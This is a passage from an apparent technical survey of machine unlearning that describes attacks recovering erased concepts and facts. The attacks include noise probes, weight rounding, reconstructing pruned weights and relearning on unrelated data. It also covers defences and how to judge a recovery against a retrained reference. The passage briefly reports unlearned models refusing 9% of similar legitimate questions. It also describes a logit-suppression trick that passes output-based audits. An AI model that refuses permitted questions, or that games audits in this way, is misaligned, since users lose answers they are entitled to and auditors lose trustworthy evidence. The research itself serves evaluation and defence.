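Testing with the benchmark's seed gave a fairly accurate estimate of each method's overall failure rate but did not show which prompts were safe. If every apparently safe prompt had a 7% chance of failing on each attempt after ESD, and the attempts were independent, trying 20 seeds would produce at least one failure for 77% of these prompts. The real share is probably lower, since some prompts fail much more often than others.

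The problem was much smaller for harmless objects. With four removal methods, including ESD, a classifier recognised the erased object in at most 1.2% of images on average across ten classes, so trying another seed usually won't bring back an erased object such as a church.

This is useful evidence because the concept doesn't come from a target picture or another model. But residual knowledge of nudity is hard to measure, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced nudity after being retrained on filtered images. Some of the re-emergence might therefore also occur in a retrained reference model.

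Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the failures to how developers sample noise during unlearning. Most draws don't produce the concept, so training on them does little to remove it, while the few that do get little emphasis. The researchers instead draw 20 noise vectors, score the resulting images with a classifier, and train on the four whose images show the concept most strongly, giving more weight to higher scores. This reduced the re-emergence rate from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 25% to 10% for a method called EAP. They acknowledge that very rare starting noise could still bring the concept back.

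### Avoidance and destruction

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) propose two models of what erasure might do. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. The probability that a generator draws image x for prompt c is

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x) is how likely the model is to draw image x without a prompt. Guidance comes from P(c | x), which measures how well the image fits prompt c. Guidance-based avoidance changes the guidance so that the word "church" steers the model towards other images, but the model remains as likely as before to draw churches without a prompt. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to draw churches at all, even though the guidance still points towards them.

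ESD and UCE are avoidance methods almost by design, since both target the model's response to a name. To see what happens in practice, Lu and colleagues tested seven removal methods on 13 concepts, generating more than 100,000 images. They used adversarial prompts as well as several probes that help the model in different ways.

The inpainting probe hides the middle of a picture of the erased concept and has the unlearned model fill it in. Models unlearned with a method called Task Vector resisted adversarial prompts but still filled the gap with recognisable images of the supposedly erased concept. However, the visible border helps the model considerably, especially when the concept is a style, because the brushwork around the gap shows what should go in it.

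In the completion probe, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and the unlearned model does the rest. Models unlearned with RECE, which extends UCE to resist adversarial prompts, reproduced erased concepts surprisingly well. But the early steps fix the overall content of a picture, as Li and colleagues note in their work on IVO, so the original model's steps may already have determined that the picture will contain an erased concept, such as a church, with the unlearned model adding mainly detail.

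The noise probe gives the model much less help. It uses the original prompt and adds fresh random noise n at every step:

xₜ₋₁ = denoised estimate + σₜ · n

The size of σₜ depends on a setting that normally ranges from 0, which gives the deterministic DDIM sampler, to 1. Lu and colleagues raised it above 1 to push the image further from its usual path. This recovered churches after UCE and both versions of ESD in cases where learned words and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed. The method used no optimisation, random noise contains no information about churches, and choosing the best noise level could add at most a few bits of information. This is therefore probably the best evidence of residual knowledge from any search over noise.

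Another probe trains a small classifier to recognise the concept in partly denoised images, and uses its gradient to steer each denoising step towards a higher classifier score. It revealed traces of concepts in models where the other probes had failed. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it might also guide a model that was never trained on images of churches to generate something similar to one.

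Finally, Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened the erasure and looked at the images the model produced when prompted for the erased concept. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images of the concept deteriorated gradually, as one would expect if these methods destroyed the model's knowledge of it. With both versions of ESD, the model switched abruptly to various other subjects. They conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

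The division between avoidance and destruction is imperfect, since Task Vector looks like destruction in this last test but still fails the inpainting probe. The division still suggests a better test of inversion with an empty prompt, which bypasses the guidance and depends on the model's unprompted predictions. This attack should succeed after avoidance and fail after destruction. The twelve removal methods in the TINA+ experiments included neither gradient ascent nor Task Vector, so it is still unknown whether TINA+ distinguishes avoidance from destruction.

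## Rounding, pruning and unrelated fine-tuning

An attacker can change an unlearned model's weights without using any material about the target, by rounding them to save memory, filling in weights that the developer set to zero, or fine-tuning the model on something else. If the target comes back, it can only have come from the unlearned model's weights. Recovering it with starting noise or a soft prompt is weaker evidence that the model retained it, because the noise can contain a whole picture and the prompt a whole answer.

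Information theory makes this precise. Let T be the target knowledge, u the unlearned weights, and D any other data the attacker uses. If D is independent of both T and u, then for any procedure f

I(T; f(u, D)) ≤ I(T; u)

where I(T; u) is how much the weights reveal about the target. Processing can make that information easier to see but can't add to it. This is why these recoveries are strong evidence of residual knowledge, provided that D really is unrelated and that a retrained reference could not produce the same answers by guessing.

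### Rounding the weights

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. People who run them often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which is called quantization. Four bits allow only 16 values. Suppose these values are spaced 0.1 apart between −0.7 and 0.7, and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.32 to 0.28. Both numbers round to 0.3, so the unlearning update is lost. With 8 bits over the same range, the values are only about 0.0055 apart. The two weights then round to roughly 0.320 and 0.281, and the update survives.

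Rounding makes other updates larger. A weight that moves from 0.36 to 0.34 crosses the midpoint between two marks, so it rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.4, and a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1. If the weights are spread evenly between the marks, rounding erases an update of 0.02 in 80% of them and makes it five times larger in the other 20%, so the average change stays the same. Whether the knowledge returns therefore depends on whether a few large changes suppress it as well as many small ones did, and this has to be tested.

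Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, argue that small updates make unlearning fragile in general. Suppose unlearning moves the weights a distance ρ and raises the loss on the forget set by M. The slope of that loss at the unlearned model is then at least

M/ρ − L·ρ

where L limits how quickly the slope can change. A big effect from a short move requires a steep slope, so another short move could undo it. But it would have to be in the right direction, and rounding doesn't choose its direction. The argument shows that a small restoring change exists, not that rounding will find it.

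Khan and Sohel unlearned 20 TOFU authors from Llama-3-8B. They kept the model's own weights fixed at 4 bits, trained a 16-bit low-rank adapter on top, and then simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten questions for the four methods that had passed the audit at 16 bits. SCRUB is related to gradient ascent.

| Unlearning method | Adapter at 16 bits | Adapter at 4 bits |
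|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.8% | 15.1% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Accuracy on the retain set barely changed, so rounding had not undone all the training. The recovery was only partial, since methods that had hardly unlearned anything scored between 55% and 62% after the same rounding. The SalUn figure comes from a lucky run. Over three runs with the same settings, SalUn averaged 10% after rounding.

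Khan and Sohel's simulated 8-bit rounding probably damaged the models, which casts doubt on their conclusion that 8-bit storage is harmless. After rounding, accuracy on the forgotten questions was zero for every method, even those that had failed to unlearn. Negative Preference Optimization had left accuracy at 63.6%, and harmless rounding should not have changed that. The 8-bit simulation used a single spacing set by the largest weight, while the 4-bit one used a separate spacing for each row of weights. One unusually large weight could therefore have caused many others to be rounded to zero in the 8-bit simulation.

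Their tests with real quantization software gave the opposite result. When they merged the adapter into the model before rounding, 4-bit storage restored no knowledge, while 8-bit storage restored a little after both versions of gradient ascent. Rounding also failed to restore knowledge on questions about ten historical figures, where simulated 4-bit rounding lowered the gradient ascent model's accuracy from 11% to 3%. However, an earlier paper that Khan and Sohel cite found that rounding merged models weakened unlearning. The effect seems real but heavily dependent on the rounding scheme, so a developer should test the exact format that users will run.

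Khan and Sohel's defence includes the rounded model in the training. It minimises

−L_f(w) − α · L_f(round(w)) + λ · L_r(w)

where L_f and L_r are the losses on the forget and retain sets. The rounded weights change in jumps, which gives no useful gradient, so the training calculates the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. In three runs out of three, accuracy on the forgotten questions stayed below 5% at every precision. But accuracy on the retain set was about 4.5%, compared with 52.1% after plain gradient ascent. Rounding can hardly recover one set of facts from a model that has lost nearly all of them. A weaker version kept retain accuracy at 31.7% but left 27.5% of the forgotten answers in place before any rounding.

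### Filling in pruned weights

Some developers unlearn by pruning, which sets the weights most closely tied to a concept to zero. This needs no training, but trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so an attacker can find the pruned weights by looking for zeros. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the positions of these zeros to revive concepts that the pruning method ConceptPrune had removed from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

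The first experiment tested what an attacker would need to know about the missing weights. Filling them in with correct signs and random magnitudes revived concepts much better than using correct magnitudes and random signs. The attack therefore focuses on working out whether each missing weight was positive or negative.

It treats each weight matrix as a table with gaps. The rows of a trained matrix are partly predictable from one another, because they tend to combine a limited number of shared patterns. Suppose one row begins 0.2, −0.1 and the next begins 0.4 followed by a gap. If the second row is a multiple of the first, the missing weight is −0.2. Real matrices follow such patterns only loosely, so the attack looks for a complete matrix M that minimises

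½ · Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)² + λ · ‖M‖\*

The sum covers the surviving weights X, and ‖M‖\* is the nuclear norm, a penalty that favours matrices built from few patterns.

This estimates the magnitudes poorly but gets more than 70% of the signs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger estimates are more likely to have the right sign, so the attack keeps the largest 60% and leaves the rest at zero. It gives each restored weight the largest magnitude among the surviving weights of the same neuron. The procedure takes about seven minutes and uses no images or training.

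The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object in 500 images.

| Object | Original model | After pruning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 86% | 8% | 63% |
| Golf ball | 81% | 16% | 56% |
| Parachute | 94% | 6% | 71% |
| French horn | 99% | 2% | 26% |
| Average of 12 objects | 92% | 8% | 54% |

The magnitudes mattered too. With the same signs but average magnitudes instead of the largest ones, the attack reached only 16%. The attack was also much less effective for nudity. On a large set of prompts, pruning had reduced detections from 461 to 74, and the attack raised them only to 118.

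Some of the improvement is general repair, since accuracy on the objects that pruning was meant to preserve also rose, from 80% to 91%, but that change is much smaller than for churches. The attacker supplies no picture of a church and needs the word "church" only to prompt the repaired model, so this is some of the best evidence of residual knowledge in an image generator. The surviving weights contained enough information to rebuild a rough version of the missing ones.

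Rounding the same pruned models to 4 bits achieved little, with an average of 12%. This makes sense, because weights pruned to zero stay at zero when rounded. French horns were a strange exception, rising from 2% to 36%, which is higher than with the sign attack.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with random noise so that an attacker can't find them. If a share α of all weights is filler, the probability that a weight close to zero is filler is

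p = α·A / [α·A + (1 − α)·B]

where A is the share of filler weights that close to zero and B is the same share for ordinary weights. As an invented example, let 2% of the weights be filler. If the noise is so faint that all of it falls in a range containing only 1% of the ordinary weights, then p is 67%, and the attacker can find most of the gaps. If the noise has the same spread as ordinary weights, p drops to 2%, which is no better than picking at random.

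Noise that strong may damage the pictures. In tests on a model that had unlearned golf balls, faint noise preserved both the erasure and the model's ability to generate other objects, but strong noise harmed performance. The defence also doesn't protect against someone who has the original model and can compare the two models' weights directly.

### Why unrelated training can undo suppression

A small training step of size s on new data changes the loss on the forgotten text by about

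−s · (g_new · g_forgotten)

where g_new and g_forgotten are the gradients for the two texts. If these gradients point partly in the same direction, learning the new text also makes the forgotten text more likely. They needn't have a subject in common. All English text relies on the same grammar, and all questions and answers rely on the same habits of answering. If unlearning suppressed a fact by disturbing these shared skills, training on almost anything could repair them.

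Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared rounding with other attacks in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They used gradient ascent to remove scientific abstracts and program code from Yi-6B over 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.90% to zero. It stayed at zero after they rounded the weights to 4 bits. Five examples in the prompt raised it to 0.01%, and paraphrased inputs and a jailbreak prompt each raised it to 0.03%. Relearning restored it to 78.21%.

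They also varied the data used for relearning. The table's first column gives the amount of this data as a share of the forget set's size.

| Amount of data | Forgotten text | Retained text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

Recovery after training on the forgotten text is weak evidence, because that text contains the answers. The last column, which shows recovery after unrelated training, is more interesting, but unlearning had badly damaged the model. In a similar run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retained text fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Training such a model on any ordinary text will teach it to predict common words again. After unrelated training, it scored 65.66% on the forgotten text, almost the same as the original model's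 score on the retained text. The two texts may differ in difficulty, but the model could have recovered mostly general ability and little that is specific to the forgotten documents.

The rounding and prompt attacks failed because the model was too damaged to respond. An auditor who had tried only these would have seen four scores near zero and might have wrongly concluded that the text had been erased.

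Relearning does not always restore what a model has unlearned. When Xu and colleagues used a much higher learning rate for the unlearning, retraining on the whole forget set raised accuracy only from zero to 2.1%, but the model was also useless for everything else. WAGLE, a more selective method that changes the weights that matter most for the forget set, did better. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten text to 27.8% while keeping 51.4% on the retained text, and unrelated training raised accuracy on the forgotten text only to 31.5%. The researchers call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is warranted because this test restricted the attacker to unrelated data. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

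### Sentence form matters more than topic

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the sentence form of the text used for relearning matters more than its topic. Researchers had assumed that text on the forgotten topic works best. The team unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B and tested whether the model could again give an author's full name when asked for the author born in a certain place on a certain date.

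They fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets of questions. The first asked other things about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for full names in the usual wording, but about authors the model was supposed to keep. To measure how alike two sentences were, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

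The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and those about the same authors 0.23.

Across gradient ascent, Negative Preference Optimization and SCRUB, fine-tuning on questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even with long training, while questions about other authors needed only a few steps. The questions about other authors never mention the forgotten names, so the names they restored must have come from the model. This recovery is much stronger evidence of residual knowledge than the same recovery from questions about the same authors would have been, because those questions mention the names repeatedly.

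A typical answer begins "The full name of the author is" and ends with the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on the two parts separately and found that unlearning raised it more for the stock phrase than for the name. The phrase appears in many answers, so unlearning each of them makes it less likely, while each name appears in only a few. Training on other authors restores the phrase, and the model can then complete it with the unlearned name.

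Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, an earlier benchmark that had concluded topic was the main factor. BLUR trained on each set of texts for one full pass, so larger sets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For the Harry Potter questions, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter.

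That result doesn't fit the sentence-form explanation especially well either. The filler and the descriptions both led to recovery, even though their similarity to the target questions was very low (0.18 and 0.19, respectively). Character edits are a crude measure of grammar, and some suppression may be so shallow that almost any training disturbs it.

As a defence, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that no single phrase absorbed most of the training. The losses on phrases and names then stayed about equal, and after 50 unlearning steps, the questions about other authors no longer brought back any names. Unlearning also needed fewer steps, so it did less damage, and an average performance score on the retain set rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

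This test favours the defence somewhat, because the attack still used the old wording, which no longer matched most of the forget set. An attacker could vary the wording of the fine-tuning questions too.

### Unlearning built to last

*Unlearning That Lasts* describes a method that holds up better against further training. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train the model to answer "No idea" to forgotten questions and to match the original model on everything in the retain set. Earlier methods did something similar, but this one, JensUn, uses a different loss. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

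½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

Let q be the probability the model gives to the next word of the refusal. With the ordinary KL loss, the size of the gradient is 2(1 − q). With the new loss it is

q(1 − q) · log[(1 + q)/q]

Before unlearning, q is tiny. At q = 0.001, the first gradient is about 2 and the second about 0.007. JensUn therefore starts with small updates, which gives the retain-set term time to protect the rest of the model, and training can run longer without ruining it.

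Singh and colleagues tested it on 100 questions about five obscure historical subjects, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They asked each question in many wordings and counted it as remembered if any answer was correct. By this measure, the original Llama-3.2-3B scored 76%. The table shows the results after 400 steps of unlearning and after further training on either 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions or the retain set.

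| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Refusal training with the KL loss | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

For the first two methods, training on the unrelated questions alone restored more than half of the original score. This is better evidence than the recovery in Yi-6B, because the models still worked and the answers were specific names, dates and numbers. JensUn resisted the same training, and its score was zero after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. A judge also rated its ordinary answers about as good as the original model's.

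Some knowledge can still be recovered after JensUn. With only 200 steps of unlearning, training on the retain set raised the score to 23%, so the length of unlearning matters as well as the loss. When Singh and colleagues gave the attacker the answers for two of the five subjects, 9 of the 60 held-out facts about the other three came back after 1,000 steps. On a harder benchmark about famous people, JensUn left 16.3% of fill-in-the-blank questions answerable before any attack. It also made the model refuse or give broken answers to 9% of questions that resembled the Cod Wars ones but concerned other events. Singh and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters.

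### Hardening an image generator

Image generators have the same weakness. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures of other subjects, in ten stages. The early stages used the subjects closest to the erased concept, so some of the pictures were related to it. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the images matched its name nearly as well as the original model's images did.

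When Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) had changed the layers outside cross-attention, the model could generate golf balls again after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures, but Van Gogh's style didn't return until the sixth stage. Aladawi and colleagues attribute the difference to style being spread over more of the network. Van Gogh's style never returned when ESD had changed only cross-attention.

Their defence gives an unlearned model another 100 training steps. It first runs the generator on prompts for concepts that look like the target, and finds the main directions of the signals entering each layer. It then removes those directions from every gradient g:

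g ← g − g·P

where P projects onto them. The extra training can continue the erasure without changing how the layers respond to the lookalikes. It takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for a rival defence that simulates attacks during training.

With this hardening, Van Gogh's style peaked at 28.6%, just below the threshold for a revival, instead of 71.4%. Golf balls still returned, but at the fourth stage instead of the first. The best lookalikes were objects such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls. Other sports balls, which are closer in meaning but look less similar, delayed the revival only to the second stage.

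Aladawi and colleagues say that the projection prevents later fine-tuning from undoing the erasure. But it applies only to the defender's own steps and doesn't restrict what someone else later does to the weights. The only support for the defence is therefore these tests, which cover two concepts. When ESD had changed only cross-attention, golf balls returned at the fourth stage with or without the projection, probably because the other layers could still draw a golf ball and the fine-tuning only had to reconnect it to its name.

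## What a recovery shows about erasure

When an attack makes an unlearned model draw a church or name the birthplace of an author it was meant to forget, the recovered content may have come from any of four sources. The unlearned weights may have kept it. The attack's inputs, such as a prompt, starting noise or a few training pictures, may have contained it. Another model, usually the original, may have supplied it. Or the attacked model may have constructed it from general knowledge, as a generator that can draw towers and stone walls might construct a church. Only the first case shows that the erasure failed. General knowledge is also in the weights, but a reference model retrained without the erased data would have it too.

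The table sorts the main attacks by whether their inputs or another model could account for what they recover. It has no column for general knowledge because whether that could explain a recovery depends more on the target than on the attack. A model might guess which language an author writes in, but it is unlikely to guess the author's full name.

| Attack | Could its inputs supply the content? | Could another model supply it? |
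|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights, or filling in pruned ones | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No | No |
| Asking in another language, sampling repeatedly or trying new random seeds | Hardly | No |
| Concept arithmetic | Hardly | No |
| Steering with anonymous versions of the question | Hardly | No |
| Steering against the shift measured on other authors | No | Hardly |
| Soft prompts tested on held-out facts | Only if the facts are related | No |
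| Questions rewritten by a model that sees the answer | In part, as hints | No |
| A new word or an adapter fitted to a few pictures | In part | No |
| Starting noise fitted to the original model's predictions | In part | In part |
| Starting noise computed from a picture of the target | Yes | No |
| Soft prompts fitted to complete answers | Yes | No |
| Relearning on the forget set | Yes | No |
| Concept Score Relearning | No | Yes |
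| Reverse-guided fine-tuning | No | Yes, if the original was the teacher |
| Reversed model guidance | In part | Yes |

Even unrelated training data can help a model guess. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. It may have learned what kind of option tends to be right. This casts doubt on multiple-choice recoveries that follow fine-tuning on other TOFU facts, but much less on the full names that Yoon and colleagues recovered, which a model would have to produce without options to choose from.

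Feng and colleagues also cite a model unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU) whose score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on just five samples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4%. Five samples can't contain the answers to well over a thousand questions, so the recovery is hard to explain as new learning.

They are more suspicious of a prompt search from the same earlier research, which found 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55%. At 15 bits each, these tokens can carry about 1,500 bits. Answering 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions correctly takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt was long enough to contain the answers. However, the researchers had fitted it to fewer than ten questions, and it is unclear how it could have come to include answers to the others.

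To test the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then fitted a prompt to that model using seven questions. When they gave the prompt to the plain version of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried answers over from the trained copy, or it may have helped the plain model with multiple-choice questions. Either way, the plain model gained about 14 percentage points even though it had no unlearning to reverse.

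### Weighing a recovery against a control

A control shows how often an attack succeeds on models that never had the knowledge. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after a success = odds before · P(success | knowledge kept) / P(success | knowledge never there)

An attack that succeeds less often can provide much better evidence that a model has kept some knowledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability is 50% before any attack. If an attack succeeds on 80% of models that kept the knowledge and 75% of models that never had it, the ratio is 80/75, or about 1.07, and a success raises the probability to only 52%. If another attack succeeds on 60% of models that kept it and 5% of models that never had it, the ratio is 12, and a success raises the probability to 92%.

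Even a 100% recovery rate is hard to interpret without a control that shows how often the same method succeeds on a model that lacks the target knowledge. Chen and colleagues' soft prompts can force a model to output random strings, so they succeed about as often whether or not the model retains that knowledge. The right control is a model retrained without the target data, because an untrained network, like the one used to check TINA, lacks general knowledge as well as the target.

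### Three definitions of erasure

Researchers use the word "erasure" in at least three senses. The loosest requires only that the target not appear in ordinary use. *UNO* calls this behavioural suppression and writes it as

P(similarity(x, forget set) ≥ δ) ≤ ε

where x is a sample from the unlearned model, δ is the degree of resemblance that counts, and ε is how often it may occur. A model can meet this definition with all its knowledge intact, for example by refusing to answer.

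A stricter definition of erasure requires that none of the attacks on a stated list can recover the target knowledge. A model can meet this definition and still hold knowledge that some other attack could recover. The definition can also be impossible to meet, because if the list includes soft prompts fitted to the full answers, even a model that never learned those answers will fail.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses a stricter definition, which requires that nobody be able to recover the target from the outputs or the hidden states. The paper derives separate bounds for the two, because changing only the part of the model that turns hidden states into text removes nothing from the hidden states. But even a retrained reference model could fail this definition, taken literally, because it might infer an author's language from the author's name.

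Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference avoids that problem. The unlearned model only has to show no advantage over the reference when someone questions, attacks or retrains both. Testing outputs alone isn't enough, because Lee and colleagues made a student model that matched the reference's outputs but still relearned the removed skill much faster.

This definition allows an unlearned model to produce the target whenever the reference could. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) notes that a model retrained without a phone number might still generate it from what it learned about other numbers. Likewise, an image generator retrained without copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something very like him. The result depends on whether the developer also leaves out related images, such as photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. A developer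 who has to prevent certain outputs could therefore match the reference perfectly and still fail. Matching it also gives no protection against someone who compares the unlearned model with the original.

An unlearned model can also do worse than the reference on the forgotten subject. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests that put background about that subject, such as a book summary, in the prompt. Some unlearned models still avoid the subject, although a reference model never trained on the book could answer from the summary. Like unusual refusals, this avoidance can reveal what was unlearned. For privacy, the unlearned model should therefore perform neither better nor worse than the reference on the forgotten subject.

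There is also no single reference model to match. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught nine small language models a few invented facts, some to keep and some to forget. They trained reference models on the same data without the facts to forget. When they repeated this training, the loss on individual facts typically varied by up to 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the most variable family of models, the figure was 2.92 nats, a factor of more than 18. Differences smaller than this variation aren't evidence that an unlearned model has an advantage.

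The wording of the questions also matters. In the same experiments, some unlearned models matched the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning, but on new paraphrases their loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned. The forgotten answers were therefore about 17 times as probable as they should have been. Choosing the model closest to the reference on familiar phrasings can thus favour one that has kept the knowledge.

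### Relearning compared with the reference

*UNO*, which compared relearning in unlearned image generators and a retrained reference, also put a number on the difference. Its researchers had removed the digit 1 from one generator and male faces from another. After 50 steps of relearning, they calculated

change in the target's share of the images, unlearned model / the same change, reference

A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recovered the target more readily than a model that had never learned it.

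The four unlearning methods gave ratios between 1.33 and 1.53 for male faces and between 0.26 and 0.29 for the digit. Gradient ascent scored zero on the digit, but that score is not very informative because the method had ruined the generator, raising its FID from 20.7 to 612.

Each ratio is based on 128 generated images. It follows from the published ratios that the target's share in the reference changed by 111 of the 128 images for the digit and 70 for the faces. The gaps between models are probably too large to be due to chance in which images were generated, but another training run might still give different ratios.

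The face results are good evidence of residual knowledge. *UNO* interprets the digit results as successful unlearning, which is less certain. A model that had never seen a 1 should learn it about as fast as the reference did, yet these models recovered less than a third as much, so something in their weights was impeding relearning. Unlearning may have removed the digit thoroughly and also done some damage, or it may have suppressed the digit too strongly for 50 steps to overcome, in which case the weights could still contain information about it. Slow relearning shows that a capability is hard to restore, which may be all a developer needs, but it doesn't measure how much information about the capability remains.

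### Slightly altered forget samples

Two models can agree on every image in the forget set and disagree on images that are almost identical. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, studied this in image classifiers. They took an image x with correct label y, added a little random noise many times to get altered copies x′, and measured

r = P(unlearned model labels x′ as y) / P(retrained reference labels x′ as y)

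If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 noisy copies and the reference model recognises 75, the ratio r is 90/75 = 1.2. The paper calls a ratio above 1 residual knowledge. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it covers only images close to the forgotten ones.

In one experiment, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was made to unlearn half the images of one class. When noise too faint to notice was added, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone left the residual knowledge ratio about as high as in the original model. In a smaller experiment, one method came close to the reference on ordinary accuracy measures but still had a ratio above 1, so those measures had missed residual knowledge.

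Gradient ascent and a method called SSD had the opposite fault. Their ratios were below 1 even without noise, and they misclassified 61% and 66% of the forgotten images, compared with 9.5% for the reference. Hsu and colleagues consider this more tolerable than residual knowledge, but an attacker could use such unusual errors to work out which images the developer removed.

They also prove that some disagreement on altered samples is inevitable, even when the two models satisfy the formal (ε, δ) definition of unlearning. The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces. Even a small region has a large boundary, so a short step from almost any point can reach a region where the models disagree. However, the probability that the proof guarantees is never more than

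2δ / (1 − e^−ε)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 0.003%. The proof also assumes that the models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which is odd for models that are supposed to be nearly the same. The proof shows that the formal guarantee can't rule out disagreement, but it doesn't show that disagreement is common.

The measured 7% is therefore the more important finding. Two reference models trained separately would also disagree on some noisy images, and that rate is the natural baseline for the 7%.

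To remedy this, Hsu and colleagues include noisy copies of the forgotten images in the unlearning, so that the model stops recognising those too. The method brought the unlearned model closer to the reference than most other methods did. But a developer normally has no reference to aim for, so it can only lower the ratio, and may lower it too far.

### When an attack fails

A failed attack is also easy to overinterpret. In the illustration with even odds, one attack succeeds on 60% of models with the knowledge and 5% of models without it. If that attack fails, the probability that the knowledge remains drops from 50% to 30%. If the attack with rates of 80% and 75% fails, the probability drops only to 44%. Additional failures add less evidence when the attacks are similar, because such attacks tend to fail for the same reason.

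Researchers draw strong conclusions from a few failed recovery attempts. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose unlearning a visual concept through many varied prompts instead of one name. Their models resisted three recovery attacks better than models unlearned by name alone, and they conclude that the method erases concepts "more fundamentally". But a method that changes the response to more prompts could produce the same resistance and leave the concept in the weights.

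Sometimes an attack fails even on the original model, so its failure after unlearning isn't evidence of erasure. *UNO* also ran membership inference, which uses a model's loss to guess whether an image was in its training data. For the male faces, the AUC was between 0.501 and 0.509 for the unlearned models, which is close to chance. But it was also 0.502 for the original model, which had trained on those faces.

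The format of an attack's data can also hide residual knowledge. Feng and colleagues unlearned WMDP biology in one model using multiple-choice questions and in another using ordinary documents. Relearning generally needed fewer samples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data. An auditor who used a different format would think the erasure was stronger than it was.

To show how badly tests of outputs can go wrong, Yang and Yeung took a model that still stored the facts and subtracted 10 from the raw scores (logits) of the tokens in the answers targeted for unlearning. This divides the odds of each such token by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A token with a probability of 99% falls to about 0.4%, even though the weights haven't changed.

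This trick was tried on 45 models, made by training each of the nine with five random seeds. In 28 cases, the suppressed model passed a test for leftover knowledge. Additional checks on how closely it resembled the reference caught most of these, but 12 passed every test that used only the model's outputs. The penalty was the same for every model, and passing depended on whether it happened to put the answers near the reference's level. An adversary who adjusted the penalty for each model would probably do better. Fine-tuning the model or looking inside it would expose the trick at once.

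Yang and Yeung also built a system that sends any question naming a forgotten subject to the base model, which never learned the facts, and every other question to the model that knows them. This system passed the test for leftover knowledge in 10 of the 45 cases. More generally, for any fixed list of questions, someone could build a model that gives the reference model's answers to those questions and the original model's answers to all others. Yang and Yeung limit this argument to tests based only on outputs, and say that testers might be able to establish more if they had access to the weights or knew how the developer trained the model.

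### Judging erasure without a reference

A developer who can't afford to retrain has to choose between unlearned models without seeing the retrained reference model. The developer can measure each model's loss on the forgotten facts, its loss on similar facts that no model ever learned, and the damage to its other abilities, but not τ, the loss that the reference would have on the forgotten facts. Yang and Yeung's identifiability theorem states that a rule for choosing a good model exists if and only if these measurements determine τ.

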